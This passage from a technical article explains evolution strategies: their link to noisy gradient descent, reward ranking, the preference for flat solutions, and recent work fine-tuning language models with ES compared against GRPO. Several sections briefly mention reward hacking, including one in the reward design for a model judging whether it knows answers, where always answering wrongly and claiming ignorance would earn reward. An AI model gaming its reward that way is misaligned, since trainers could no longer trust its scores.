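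Zhang and colleagues then asked how much better the estimate would have to be for ES to match SGD. Running ES with very large populations would have taken too much computation, so they instead added random noise to the exact gradient from backpropagation, adjusting the amount to produce whatever correlation they wanted to study. A correlation of 3.9% requires noise about 26 times as large as the gradient. On the same sequence of mini-batches, the learning curve of this noisy SGD almost coincided with that of ES, down to small rises and dips. Since the two methods had unrelated random noise, these fluctuations must have come mostly from the mini-batches. The match is good evidence that, at this small σ, ES behaves like gradient descent with added noise.

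The substitute was fast enough for runs of 40,000 updates, which Zhang and colleagues repeated 20 times. Average accuracy was 98.39% at a correlation of 4%, 98.99% at 20%, and 99.11% for ordinary SGD. They treat a correlation of 20% as equivalent to SGD. The gap of 0.12 points is small, but too large to attribute to chance over 20 runs.

To find the population that gives a correlation of 20%, Zhang and colleagues held the weights fixed and kept scoring pseudo-offspring, re-estimating the gradient after every further 1,000. They needed about 274,000. This again fits the formula with mirrored pairs, which gives 20.0% for 137,000 directions, whereas 274,000 directions would give about 28%. Each update would then require 274,000 evaluations of the network to do roughly what SGD does with one forward and one backward pass. They therefore don't recommend ES for supervised learning, where the correct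 answers are available and backpropagation works. They argue for it in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods also have to use noisy estimates.

They also found ways to compute the estimate faster or improve it. Combining 10,000 full-length noise vectors took one processor about 90 seconds per update. When each pseudo-offspring changed only one block of up to 5,000 weights, combining the noise from 50,000 of them took 1.4 seconds, and the network learned equally well. In another variant, each pseudo-offspring got its own random set of images instead of a shared mini-batch. Each update then drew on much more of the training data, and accuracy after 2,000 updates rose from 96.99% to 97.44%.

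With these individual image sets and a smaller network of 28,938 weights, ES reached 99% using 50,000 pseudo-offspring. With 10,000, it stalled at about 98.7% even when the researchers trained for twice as long. The alignment formula may explain why the larger population helped. For a network of this size, assuming mirrored pairs, it gives an alignment of at most 38% with 10,000 pseudo-offspring and 68% with 50,000. For 30 copies of a language model with four billion weights, it gives less than 0.01%.

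Zhang and colleagues warn that their MNIST results may not generalize to other problems, even when the networks have a similar number of weights. MNIST's rewards contain no randomness from a game or simulator, so the researchers could use a very small σ. They expect noisy tasks to need a larger σ, and the update resembles gradient descent less as σ grows.

### What ranking the rewards changes

The derivation weights each copy in the average by its raw reward. In their Atari and robot experiments, Salimans and colleagues used ranks instead. A typical scheme sorts the copies by reward and gives them evenly spaced values from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best. Four copies get −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5 whether their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 1,000 or 0, 1, 2 and 3. Any change to the reward function that keeps the order of the copies therefore does not change the update. Wierstra, Schaul and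 colleagues (2011) introduced ranks for this reason in *Natural Evolution Strategies*.

A copy's rank depends on the other copies, and therefore on where the parent is. With many copies, the value assigned to weights z at update t approaches

$$W_t(z) \;=\; \Pr\big[F(z') < F(z)\big] - \tfrac12 ,$$

where z′ is another random copy of the current parent. The average of W over the current cloud is always zero, however good or bad the parent is, because a random copy beats half the others on average. Average rank therefore can't be a fixed hill for the algorithm to climb. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) resolves the difficulty by holding the ranking rule fixed at the current cloud while taking the gradient, then replacing it with a new rule after the step. In these terms, each ranked update moves the parent in the direction that most increases the chance that a copy from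 the shifted cloud would outscore a copy from the present one.

Ranking the rewards can move the parent toward copies that win more often but have a lower average reward. Suppose every copy to the left of the parent scores 0, while copies to the right score 1 nine times out of ten and −100 the rest of the time. The average is 0 on the left and −9.1 on the right, so raw rewards move the parent left. But a copy on the right beats a copy on the left 90% of the time, so ranks move the parent right. Ranking reduces the influence of rare disasters as well as lucky scores.

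This conflict can't arise on a straight slope with no noise in the rewards, because a copy's rank then depends only on how far its noise vector points along the gradient. The expected update therefore still follows the gradient, and replacing rewards with ranks lowers the update's alignment with the gradient by only about 2%. Ranking discards the steepness of the slope, since a spread of a millionth of a point between the copies' rewards produces the same ranks as a spread of a million points.

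Recent work on language models mostly converts rewards to z-scores by subtracting the copies' average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the relative sizes of the differences between rewards, so a rare, very low reward still has a large effect on the update. For a given set of copies, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step.

The same reasoning applies to the 1970s strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested on Atari, which gives every copy below rank 50 a weight of zero. On a straight slope, the noise vectors of the best 50 point towards the gradient on average, and their perpendicular parts average out to zero. A rule that discards 748 of its 798 copies therefore still estimates the gradient's direction, provided that it averages the remaining 50 into one parent.

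## How evaluating perturbed networks favours robust parameters

ES climbs the smoothed objective J rather than the parent's own fitness F, so it disfavours a network that scores well only at one exact setting of its weights. Nearby settings score poorly, which makes J low. How low J is depends on σ and on how sharply fitness curves around the parent.

### The penalty on curvature

If fitness is smooth and σ is small, the fitness of one copy is approximately

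$$F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) \;\approx\; F(\theta) + \sigma\, g^{\top}\epsilon + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\epsilon^{\top}H\,\epsilon .$$

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how each slope changes as each weight changes. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ε and −ε are equally likely. In the last term, the product of the noise on two different weights also averages to zero, while the square of the noise on a single weight averages to 1. That leaves only the diagonal entries of H, whose sum is its trace:

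$$J(\theta) \;\approx\; F(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr} H(\theta) .$$

At a peak, fitness curves downwards, so the trace is negative and J is lower than F. The gap is larger for sharper peaks, and doubling σ quadruples it. Because the trace adds up the curvature for every weight, slight curvature can matter in a large network. With σ = 0.02, a second derivative of −1 for a single weight lowers J by 0.0002 points of fitness, but the same curvature for each of 167,000 weights lowers it by about 33.

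In the toy network from the earlier sections, every pair of weights with a product of 5 has a perfect fitness of 0. With σ = 0.1, however, the copies' average fitness is −0.10 around (2.24, 2.24), −0.26 around (1, 5) and −1.00 around (0.5, 10), because the network multiplies the noise on each weight by the other weight. Gradient descent stops at whichever perfect pair it reaches, but ES tends to keep moving towards equal weights, where the penalty is smallest.

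Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, tested a similar problem with 200 weights, using a single mirrored pair of perturbations per update. The trace of the Hessian fell steadily with σ = 0.1, but hardly changed under gradient descent or with vanishingly small perturbations. Larger perturbations flattened the solution more but left a larger error in the loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues also proved that the method approaches the flattest of the best solutions when the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, which neural network losses generally aren't.

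### When a broad peak beats a tall one

Suppose a network has one weight, x, and its fitness has two well-separated peaks:

$$F(x) \;=\; 10\,e^{-x^2/(2\times 0.1^2)} \;+\; 5\,e^{-(x-5)^2/(2\times 1^2)} .$$

The peak at 0 has a height of 10 and a width of 0.1, and the peak at 5 has a height of 5 and a width of 1. Blurring a Gaussian peak of height h and width s with noise of scale σ reduces its height to hs/√(s² + σ²), which gives the following values of J:

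| σ | J at the tall, narrow peak | J at the low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.05 | 8.94 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 7.07 | 4.98 |
| 0.177 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 0.3 | 3.16 | 4.79 |

The preference reverses where 1/√(0.01 + σ²) = 5/√(1 + σ²). Squaring and rearranging gives 24σ² = 0.75, so σ is about 0.177. The curvature formula gives a lower value, about 0.10, because it treats each peak as a parabola that keeps falling, while the real fitness levels off at zero. The formula is reliable only when σ is small compared with the width of the peak.

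ES may not reach the broad peak even though J is higher there. It follows the local slope of J, so with σ = 0.3, a search that starts on the narrow peak stays on it. The parent would move towards the broad peak only if the copies spread far enough to reach it.

### Five artificial landscapes

Lehman and colleagues compared ES with ordinary finite differences, which follow the slope of F at a single point, on five two-dimensional fitness landscapes.

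| Landscape | Shape | ES with large σ | ES with smaller σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | A hill with a zero-fitness hole at its summit | 0.16: settles in the middle of the hole | 0.04: stays back from the hole; 0.002: sits at its edge |
| Narrowing Path | A ridge that rises as it narrows | 0.12: stops early | Gets further as σ falls |
| Fleeting Peaks | A rise interrupted by small peaks | 0.16: passes over them to the highest area | 0.048: hops between them but sticks on the last; 0.002: sticks on the first |
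| Gradient Gap | A rise interrupted by a zero-fitness band | 0.18: crosses the band | Does not cross |
| Gradient Cliff | The same rise with nothing beyond it | Stays on the high ground | Stays on the high ground |

Finite differences behaved much like ES with the smallest σ and climbed the whole of the Narrowing Path. In the Donut, the parent ended up with the worst possible fitness because the ring of copies around it scored well. This would be a poor result if the goal were a single good network, since the parent is normally the one kept after training. On the Narrowing Path, a large σ likewise kept ES from better solutions that it could have reached with a smaller σ.

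The same blurring helped on Fleeting Peaks and the Gradient Gap. Finite differences could also cross the gap with enough momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next. But momentum also carried the search over the Gradient Cliff, whereas ES crossed only when some of its copies scored well on the far side. ES gets no information from beyond the reach of its copies, and it got trapped in the Image Hard Maze, a navigation task in Such and colleagues' experiments. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the value of a large σ depends on the problem.

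### Perturbing trained humanoids

Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the simulated humanoid, using a network of about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks with each of ES, Such and colleagues' GA, and TRPO, choosing networks that scored about 6,000 points. They made 1,000 randomly perturbed versions of each network and averaged each version's score over 100 episodes. The robustness score was the median of these averages divided by the unperturbed network's average.

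With noise of σ = 0.02, the ES networks were significantly more robust than the GA or TRPO networks (p < 0.01). The TRPO networks were also significantly more robust than the GA networks, although TRPO never perturbs weights at random.

ES had trained with σ = 0.02 and the GA with σ = 0.00224, so the test at 0.02 exposed the GA's networks to about nine times the noise used in their training. Lehman and colleagues also tested the GA's networks at 0.00224 and found them still less robust than the ES networks were at 0.02, which is stronger evidence of a real difference between the methods. One likely reason is that only the top 5% of the GA's population became parents, so a line of descent could continue if about one copy in twenty did well, even if the median copy was poor.

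The researchers could not train the GA with ES's σ because larger mutations too rarely preserved or improved performance, and evolution became unstable. The methods also had different update rules, and ES trained for a million episodes while the GA trained for about 62.5 million. Weight size may matter too, since a fixed amount of noise usually disturbs large weights less than small ones. Comparing ES runs that differ only in σ would test smoothing more cleanly, but Lehman and colleagues did this only on the artificial landscapes. ES found more robust humanoid networks than the other two methods did, but the results don't show how much of the difference came from smoothing.

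ES can also end at a fairly sharp solution. Dailey and colleagues used it to tune a language model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, with σ = 0.001. They then perturbed saved versions of the model 300 times at each of several noise levels. Before tuning, the perturbed copies' average score hardly changed as the noise increased. After 500 updates, copies perturbed at the training noise level scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. Tuning had made the model more sensitive to noise, perhaps partly because the untuned model had little performance to lose. This is compatible with climbing J, which can rise while the curvature penalty grows, as long as F rises faster. The result doesn't show whether a gradient method would have produced an even sharper solution.

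Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy changed much more gradually along the direction in which ES had moved a language model's weights than along GRPO's direction. This does not prove that ES was selecting for flatness, and they attribute it to random drift in weights that hardly affect the task. Models part-way between the ES and GRPO solutions also remained accurate, which suggests that the two methods had reached the same broad region rather than separate peaks.

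### Flat solutions from gradient descent

Gradient descent can also favour flat solutions. Suppose the loss near a minimum is cx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. Each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent therefore can't settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 200.

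Mini-batches add to this effect because the slope and curvature vary from batch to batch. According to *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021), SGD tends to pick flat minima, especially with a high learning rate and small batches. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) describes two explanations, one that the noise pushes the search out of sharp minima and another that it in effect blurs the loss during training, much as ES blurs fitness.

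Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify sentences, using both their perturbation method and gradient descent. Both methods reduced an estimate of the trace, but gradient descent usually ended with the lower value. The researchers suggest that the large learning rate explains this result. Mini-batch noise can't, because they used the whole training set at every step. On simpler models trained on two standard datasets, however, the perturbation method reached flatter solutions than gradient descent, with similar accuracy.

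However, SGD does not always favour flatness, and sharpness often increases during training. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analysed a simplified network that has many equally good solutions, some arbitrarily sharp. With a small learning rate, SGD favours the solutions where the gradient varies least between mini-batches. These are the flattest solutions only if the noise in the correct answers is equally large for every output and unrelated between outputs. If one output is much noisier than another, SGD can end at a sharper solution. Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind current language models. They suggest that language data has this imbalance, because common words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

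Trainers who want flat solutions can also build the preference into backpropagation. When F is smooth, the gradient of the smoothed objective is

$$\nabla J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] .$$

A trainer can therefore optimise the same objective J as ES by adding noise to the weights, backpropagating through the perturbed network and applying the resulting gradient to the original weights. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) shows that gradient descent with this kind of noise drifts towards flatter solutions among those that fit equally well.

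Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also uses backpropagation but, as *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) explains, guards against the worst nearby perturbation, whereas ES averages over random ones. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) adapts SAM to a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The preference for robust weights thus comes from scoring perturbed networks or computing their gradients, and doesn't require an evolutionary algorithm.

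### Survival of the flattest

Ordinary evolution can also favour robustness, but through descendants. Suppose a fast type of organism leaves three offspring, which die if they mutate, and a slow type leaves two, which mutations never harm. If each offspring mutates with probability μ, the fast type has 3(1 − μ) surviving offspring on average, so the slow type outcompetes it once μ exceeds one third. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* uses "critical mutation rate" for the rate at which a population can no longer stay on a higher peak but can stay on a flatter one. This rate corresponds to the σ of 0.177 in the example with two peaks.

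Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, observed this reversal in self-copying computer programs. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, under conditions that were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the programs that had evolved at the lower rate copied themselves more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts. The researchers then made the two populations in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower copier won once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar trend in neural networks that copy themselves at a high mutation rate, with lethal mutations becoming rarer as the networks evolved.

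Biologists call selection for robustness to mutation "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that this is still survival of the fittest, since tolerance of mutation is part of fitness when mutations are common. Robustness benefits a type of organism because its mutated offspring must survive and reproduce. ES's perturbed copies have no offspring, but their scores affect the next update. According to Lehman and colleagues, high mutation rates in evolutionary algorithms favour robust solutions if the algorithm doesn't carry its best individuals over unchanged. A GA that does carry them over can keep a fragile network even if most of its mutated copies fail.

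### Tolerance of noise and behaviour

Smoothing favours networks that tolerate noise in their weights. In the toy network, the weights (2.24, 2.24) and (0.5, 10) give the same output for every input. But with σ = 0.1, perturbed copies of the second pair lose ten times as much fitness on average as copies of the first.

Behaviour matters indirectly, because some behaviours may need more precise weights than others. A humanoid gait that fails after a slight change to the weights has a low J even if the unperturbed network walks very well, so ES may settle on a slower gait that many nearby networks can produce. ES would penalise any equally fragile behaviour to the same degree, whether or not the trainer wanted it, so smoothing could prevent reward hacking only where the hack depends on precise weights.

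Lehman and colleagues speculate that networks that tolerate weight noise might also cope better with noise in their environment or with new opponents, but they did not test either idea. They also suggest that such networks might be easier to compress, because their weights need less numerical precision.

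## Fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies

In 2017, researchers used ES and genetic algorithms to train networks with at most a few million weights. Language models can have thousands of times as many. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it by adjusting the trained weights for particular tasks. When a program can score answers but there are no worked answers to imitate, they usually fine-tune with PPO or GRPO.

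In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Qiu, Gan and colleagues reported that ES could replace these methods on models with up to eight billion weights. They call their work the first successful use of ES on every weight of a model with billions of weights. That claim depends on what counts as ES, because *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a 2023 method that fine-tuned language models with a single random direction and two evaluations per update, but on supervised tasks, where the correct outputs are available.

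### Perturbing a model in place

A model with three billion weights takes up about 6 GB at two bytes per weight, so 30 noise vectors of the same length would take up 180 GB. Qiu and colleagues avoid storing them by keeping only the random seeds, as OpenAI's workers could, and by altering a single copy of the model in place. Each update runs as follows:

1. Draw a random seed for each of the N = 30 perturbed copies.
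2. For one copy at a time, generate the noise from its seed layer by layer, multiply it by σ = 0.001 and add it to the weights. Run the altered model on the training questions and record its average reward. Then generate the same noise again and subtract it, which restores the parent.
3. Convert the 30 rewards to z-scores Zᵢ.
4. Generate the noise once more and update the parent, again layer by layer:

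$$\theta_{t+1} \;=\; \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \alpha = 0.0005 .$$

If three copies scored 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, their z-scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the parent would move away from the first copy's noise and towards the third's. Here α includes the division by σ that is written separately in OpenAI's formula. With these settings, a typical weight changes by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, per update, about an eleventh of the noise added to each copy.

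The altered models answer by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. PPO and GRPO need random choices because they learn by comparing different answers from the same model. ES compares copies with different weights, so greedy decoding makes the scores less noisy without removing the variation the method needs.

Qiu and colleagues left out most of OpenAI's additions, including ranks, mirrored pairs and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Subtracting the mean reward, as z-scores do, has some of the same effect as using mirrored pairs.

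Qiu and colleagues' code also departs from the textbook algorithm by restarting the random number generator from the same seed at every layer, so the noise in different layers is partly correlated. Layers of the same shape would get identical noise and, because the update is a weighted sum of that noise, identical changes. The search would then have far fewer independent directions than the model has weights. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant difference in performance between this shortcut and fully independent noise.

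### Countdown and the choice of baseline

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program can check the answer, but the model receives a reward only after it has written out all its reasoning. After 400 updates, one model with three billion weights was trying combinations, rejecting those that were too high or too low, and checking its final equation.

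Qiu and colleagues trained seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. They used the same ES settings for every model, while for PPO and GRPO they tried four combinations of learning rate and penalty on each model and kept the best. The penalty discourages the tuned model from moving far from the original. Every method had the same budget of training answers, which for ES was three million (30 copies answering 200 puzzles in each of 500 updates).

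In the 2025 version, ES did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30 answers. The contrast was greatest on the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where ES reached 14.4% and GRPO only 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues inferred that reinforcement learning couldn't begin to improve such a weak model because the model rarely produced a good answer to learn from, whereas changing the weights could create a better model to build on.

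The revised version undermines this inference. With a different implementation, GRPO reached 13.0% on the same model, so most of the original gap came from how the baseline was implemented. The remaining gap of 1.4 points could be due to chance on a test of 2,000 puzzles. The gap was still large on Qwen-2.5-3B, where the untuned model solved 10.0% of the puzzles, Dr.GRPO (a variant of GRPO that drops two of its normalisation steps) raised this to 43.8%, and ES to 60.5%.

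The 2025 version also claimed better sample efficiency, with ES in most cases needing less than 20% of the training answers to match the final accuracy of reinforcement learning. This figure depends on the baseline too. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, ES would have had to learn very little to match GRPO's 0.5%, but matching 13.0% would have required getting most of the way to its own final score.

The claim of stronger sample efficiency does not appear in the ICML abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the conference poster or the revised description of the learning curves. The abstract emphasises delayed rewards, stability, consistency across models, and less reward hacking, which Qiu and colleagues studied in an experiment that rewarded short answers. But Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), a blog post by Qiu, still lists it among the original findings.

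### Mathematics, Sudoku and ARC-AGI

The revision added harder tasks. In mathematics, Qiu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They compared their tuned models with SimpleRL-Zero, OpenReasoner-Zero and Oat-Zero, which other groups had trained from 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models using reinforcement learning. ES was competitive with all three, but the models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

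The mathematics results are also harder to interpret because Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose saved versions of the ES model by their scores on the test benchmarks. They picked the version saved after 336 updates for its high average and the one saved after 192 updates for the best score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Choosing the best of many versions tends to inflate the result. Qiu and colleagues describe the practice as standard in the literature, so the published baselines may have had the same advantage.

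The accuracy of a model with three billion weights on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles rose from 2.5% to 69.5%, although an appendix lists 2% and 66.5%. Training took 2,500 updates. In every update, 32 copies of the model each attempted all 800 training puzzles, for a total of 64 million attempts over the whole run.

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Qiu and colleagues had the model write a program for the rule. They trained on 200 tasks for 1,500 updates with 50 copies of the model, and accuracy on 200 other tasks rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

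Neither puzzle experiment included a run with reinforcement learning. For ARC-AGI, Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 report that GRPO produced minimal gains and mostly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce. The improvement from 0.2% to 29.5% shows that ES can train a model to do the task, but establishing that it works better than GRPO would require a GRPO run on the same model with the same prompts and budget.

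### Memory, computation and communication

The clearest advantage of ES over GRPO is that it needs less memory, only a little more than running the model takes. GRPO uses backpropagation, which has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Backpropagation also produces a gradient value for every weight, and Adam stores two more numbers per weight. PPO needs additional memory for its value network.

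In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) tuned all the weights of several models on grade-school mathematics problems. On average, PPO used 18 times as much GPU memory as their version of ES, and GRPO used 10 times as much. PPO needed 314 GiB for a model with eight billion weights. If the average ratio holds for that model, ES would need about 17 GiB, slightly more than the 15 GiB that the weights occupy at two bytes each.

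The saving in computation is less certain. In the Countdown experiments, each ES update required 30 × 200 = 6,000 answers. GRPO with groups of 30 needs the same number of answers for 200 questions, then a forward and backward pass over them to compute the gradient, which ES skips. But both methods have to generate the answers one token at a time, which is slow. Total computation also depends on the number of updates. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that ES and GRPO needed similar numbers of updates to reach their best accuracy on every task except Countdown, and judged their computing requirements comparable.

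ES can also use GPUs less efficiently than GRPO. GPUs are most efficient when they generate many answers at once from the same weights, but every ES copy has different weights. The method of Qiu and colleagues therefore has to finish one copy's answers before loading the next copy's noise on the same GPU. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* avoids this by using noise with a simpler structure, built from small matrices. The GPU can then share the original weights across a batch and apply different noise to every answer, so the population can be as large as the largest batch the hardware can run.

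Machines that share the work of an update need to exchange only scores, as in OpenAI's 2017 system. In this case there are 30 scores, whereas a full gradient for a model with three billion weights would take up about 6 GB. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues published doesn't take full advantage of this, because it sends the updated weights to every process after each step.

### Comparisons by other groups

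Three groups outside Cognizant compared plain ES with GRPO in 2026. Abdi and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the published ES code against VERL, a widely used reinforcement learning library. Hoy and colleagues, at the University of Miami and Harvard, tuned both methods. Both groups trained on 200 examples, as in the original work. Sun and colleagues, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, objected to using such a small training set and to using all of it at every update. They trained on shuffled mini-batches from the standard training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems.

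| Study | Model | Task | GRPO (%) | ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| | | GSM8K | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| | | MATH | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| | | OlympiadBench | 18.2 | 15.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| | | GSM8K | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| | | MATH | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| | | OlympiadBench | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Countdown | 74.5 | 78.6 |
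| | | Mathematics | 68.8 | 74.0 |
| | | Chemistry | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| | | Reading comprehension | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Average of several | GSM8K | 78.34 | 75.97 |

The results for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown conflict most directly with the 2025 version of the original paper, in which reinforcement learning barely improved that model. With VERL, GRPO reached 37.6%, more than twice the score of ES. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation may explain the conflict. They used one configuration for all the ES runs and another for all the GRPO runs, so ES might have done better with settings chosen for this model.

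In Hoy and colleagues' results, how ES compares with GRPO depends partly on how long ES trains. The table shows their ES scores after 300 updates. After 100 updates, ES scored 68.1% on chemistry against GRPO's 74.9%, and it led by only 0.6 points each on Countdown and reading comprehension. It led by 3.6 points on mathematics, but that test had only 500 questions.

On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues found that plain ES scored 1.75 points below PPO and 2.37 below GRPO. They attribute the gap to a tendency of ES to settle in sharp solutions. This seems to conflict with the preference for flat solutions that smoothing creates, but that preference may be weak when the noise is as small as 0.001.

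Their remedy borrows from sharpness-aware minimisation. It uses one population to find the direction of improvement, steps in the opposite direction, and scores a second population around that worse point. It then applies the resulting update to the original weights. Average accuracy rose to 78.27%, almost level with GRPO, but every update needs two rounds of scoring. A version with a smaller first population took about half the time and reached 78.02%.

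These comparisons support the claim that ES can come close to GRPO on models of this size and sometimes beat it, but not the large, consistent lead reported in the first version of the original paper. They also cover a narrow range of models. The largest in the original Countdown experiments was Llama-3.1-8B, and Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used models with one to four billion weights. Accuracy on the trained task is only one basis for comparison. Abdi and colleagues found that ES erased more of a model's earlier abilities than GRPO, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares how many problems models can solve over repeated attempts.

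### Rewards that depend on several prompts

ES needs only one score per copy of the model, and a trainer can compute that score from anything the copy does. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used such a score to train models to recognise whether they know an answer. The group includes Qiu and others from Cognizant, so the paper extends the original work rather than independently checking it.

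They asked each copy every question twice, in separate conversations. One prompt asked a trivia question, such as which city a certain singer comes from. The other asked whether the model knew the answer. Let C be 1 if the trivia answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the yes or no in the other conversation matched C. The reward was C + A, which gives:

| | Model claims to know | Model claims not to know |
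|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding A alone would encourage reward hacking, since a model could get the full reward by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns only 1 point per question, while a correct answer with a matching claim earns 2.

Park and colleagues measured the result with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It compares how often the model claims to know the answer when it is right (the hit rate) with how often it does so when it is wrong (the false alarm rate):

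$$d' \;=\; \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}) .$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that claims to know the answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong has a d′ of 0, however often that is. For Qwen-2.5-3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 after tuning. The published percentages imply that the model claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before tuning, and about 71% and 31% afterward. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also rose, from 35.7% to 51.2%.

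All five tuned models, which had between 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, ended with a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, though both answered far more of the questions correctly.

Park and colleagues argue that ES suits this objective because backpropagation can't compute gradients across separate conversations. That is true of the reward, but a policy-gradient method doesn't need to differentiate the reward. It could also train on this objective by sampling both answers and weighting each answer's gradient by the combined reward. ES makes such objectives simpler to set up because the trainer doesn't have to decide how much credit each answer deserves.

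Cognizant AI Lab has also applied ES to quantised models, which store each weight at low precision to save memory. A quantised weight can take only certain values, so a small update may be rounded away. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.0001 has no effect. The quantised version of ES carries the remainders forward until they add up to a step to the next value. It reconstructs them from the random seeds instead of storing a high-precision number for every weight.

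## How many perturbed copies a large network needs

Qiu and colleagues scored only 30 perturbed copies per update for models with billions of weights, although researchers had long assumed that ES needed populations in the thousands, according to *Beyond the Best Guess*. By the alignment formula √(n/d), an estimate from 30 random directions in a model with seven billion weights has a cosine of about 0.00007 with the true gradient. The random part of such an update is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

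Worst-case theory suggests that ES could need far more updates than the 500 in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) calculated that with n random directions and d weights, the squared length of the estimated gradient averages (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient. Steps that long overshoot where the loss curves, so the trainer may have to cut the learning rate by the same factor. For 30 directions and seven billion weights, the factor is about 233 million. ES would then need more than 23 billion updates to match 100 updates of gradient descent.

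### Weights that don't affect the reward

In the worst case, every direction matters as much as the most important one. Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the difficulty depends on a problem's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that matter to the result, rather than on the number of weights. In their example, duplicating every input feature of a linear model doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. If the two copies of a feature have weights u and v, the prediction depends only on u + v. Independent noise on u and v gives their sum √2 times as much noise as either weight has. Dividing σ by √2 and halving the learning rate therefore makes ES change the sum just as it would have changed the original weight. The difference u − v drifts at random, but it doesn't affect the predictions.

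A quadratic example shows how much this can save. Suppose that a network has a million weights but only k = 10 of them affect its fitness:

$$F \;=\; -\tfrac12\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{10}^2).$$

The parent starts one unit from the optimum, so F = −0.5, and each update uses n mirrored pairs. On a quadratic, a mirrored pair measures the slope along its line exactly. With learning rate α, the expected gain in fitness from one update is

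$$\alpha \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{k+n+1}{n}.$$

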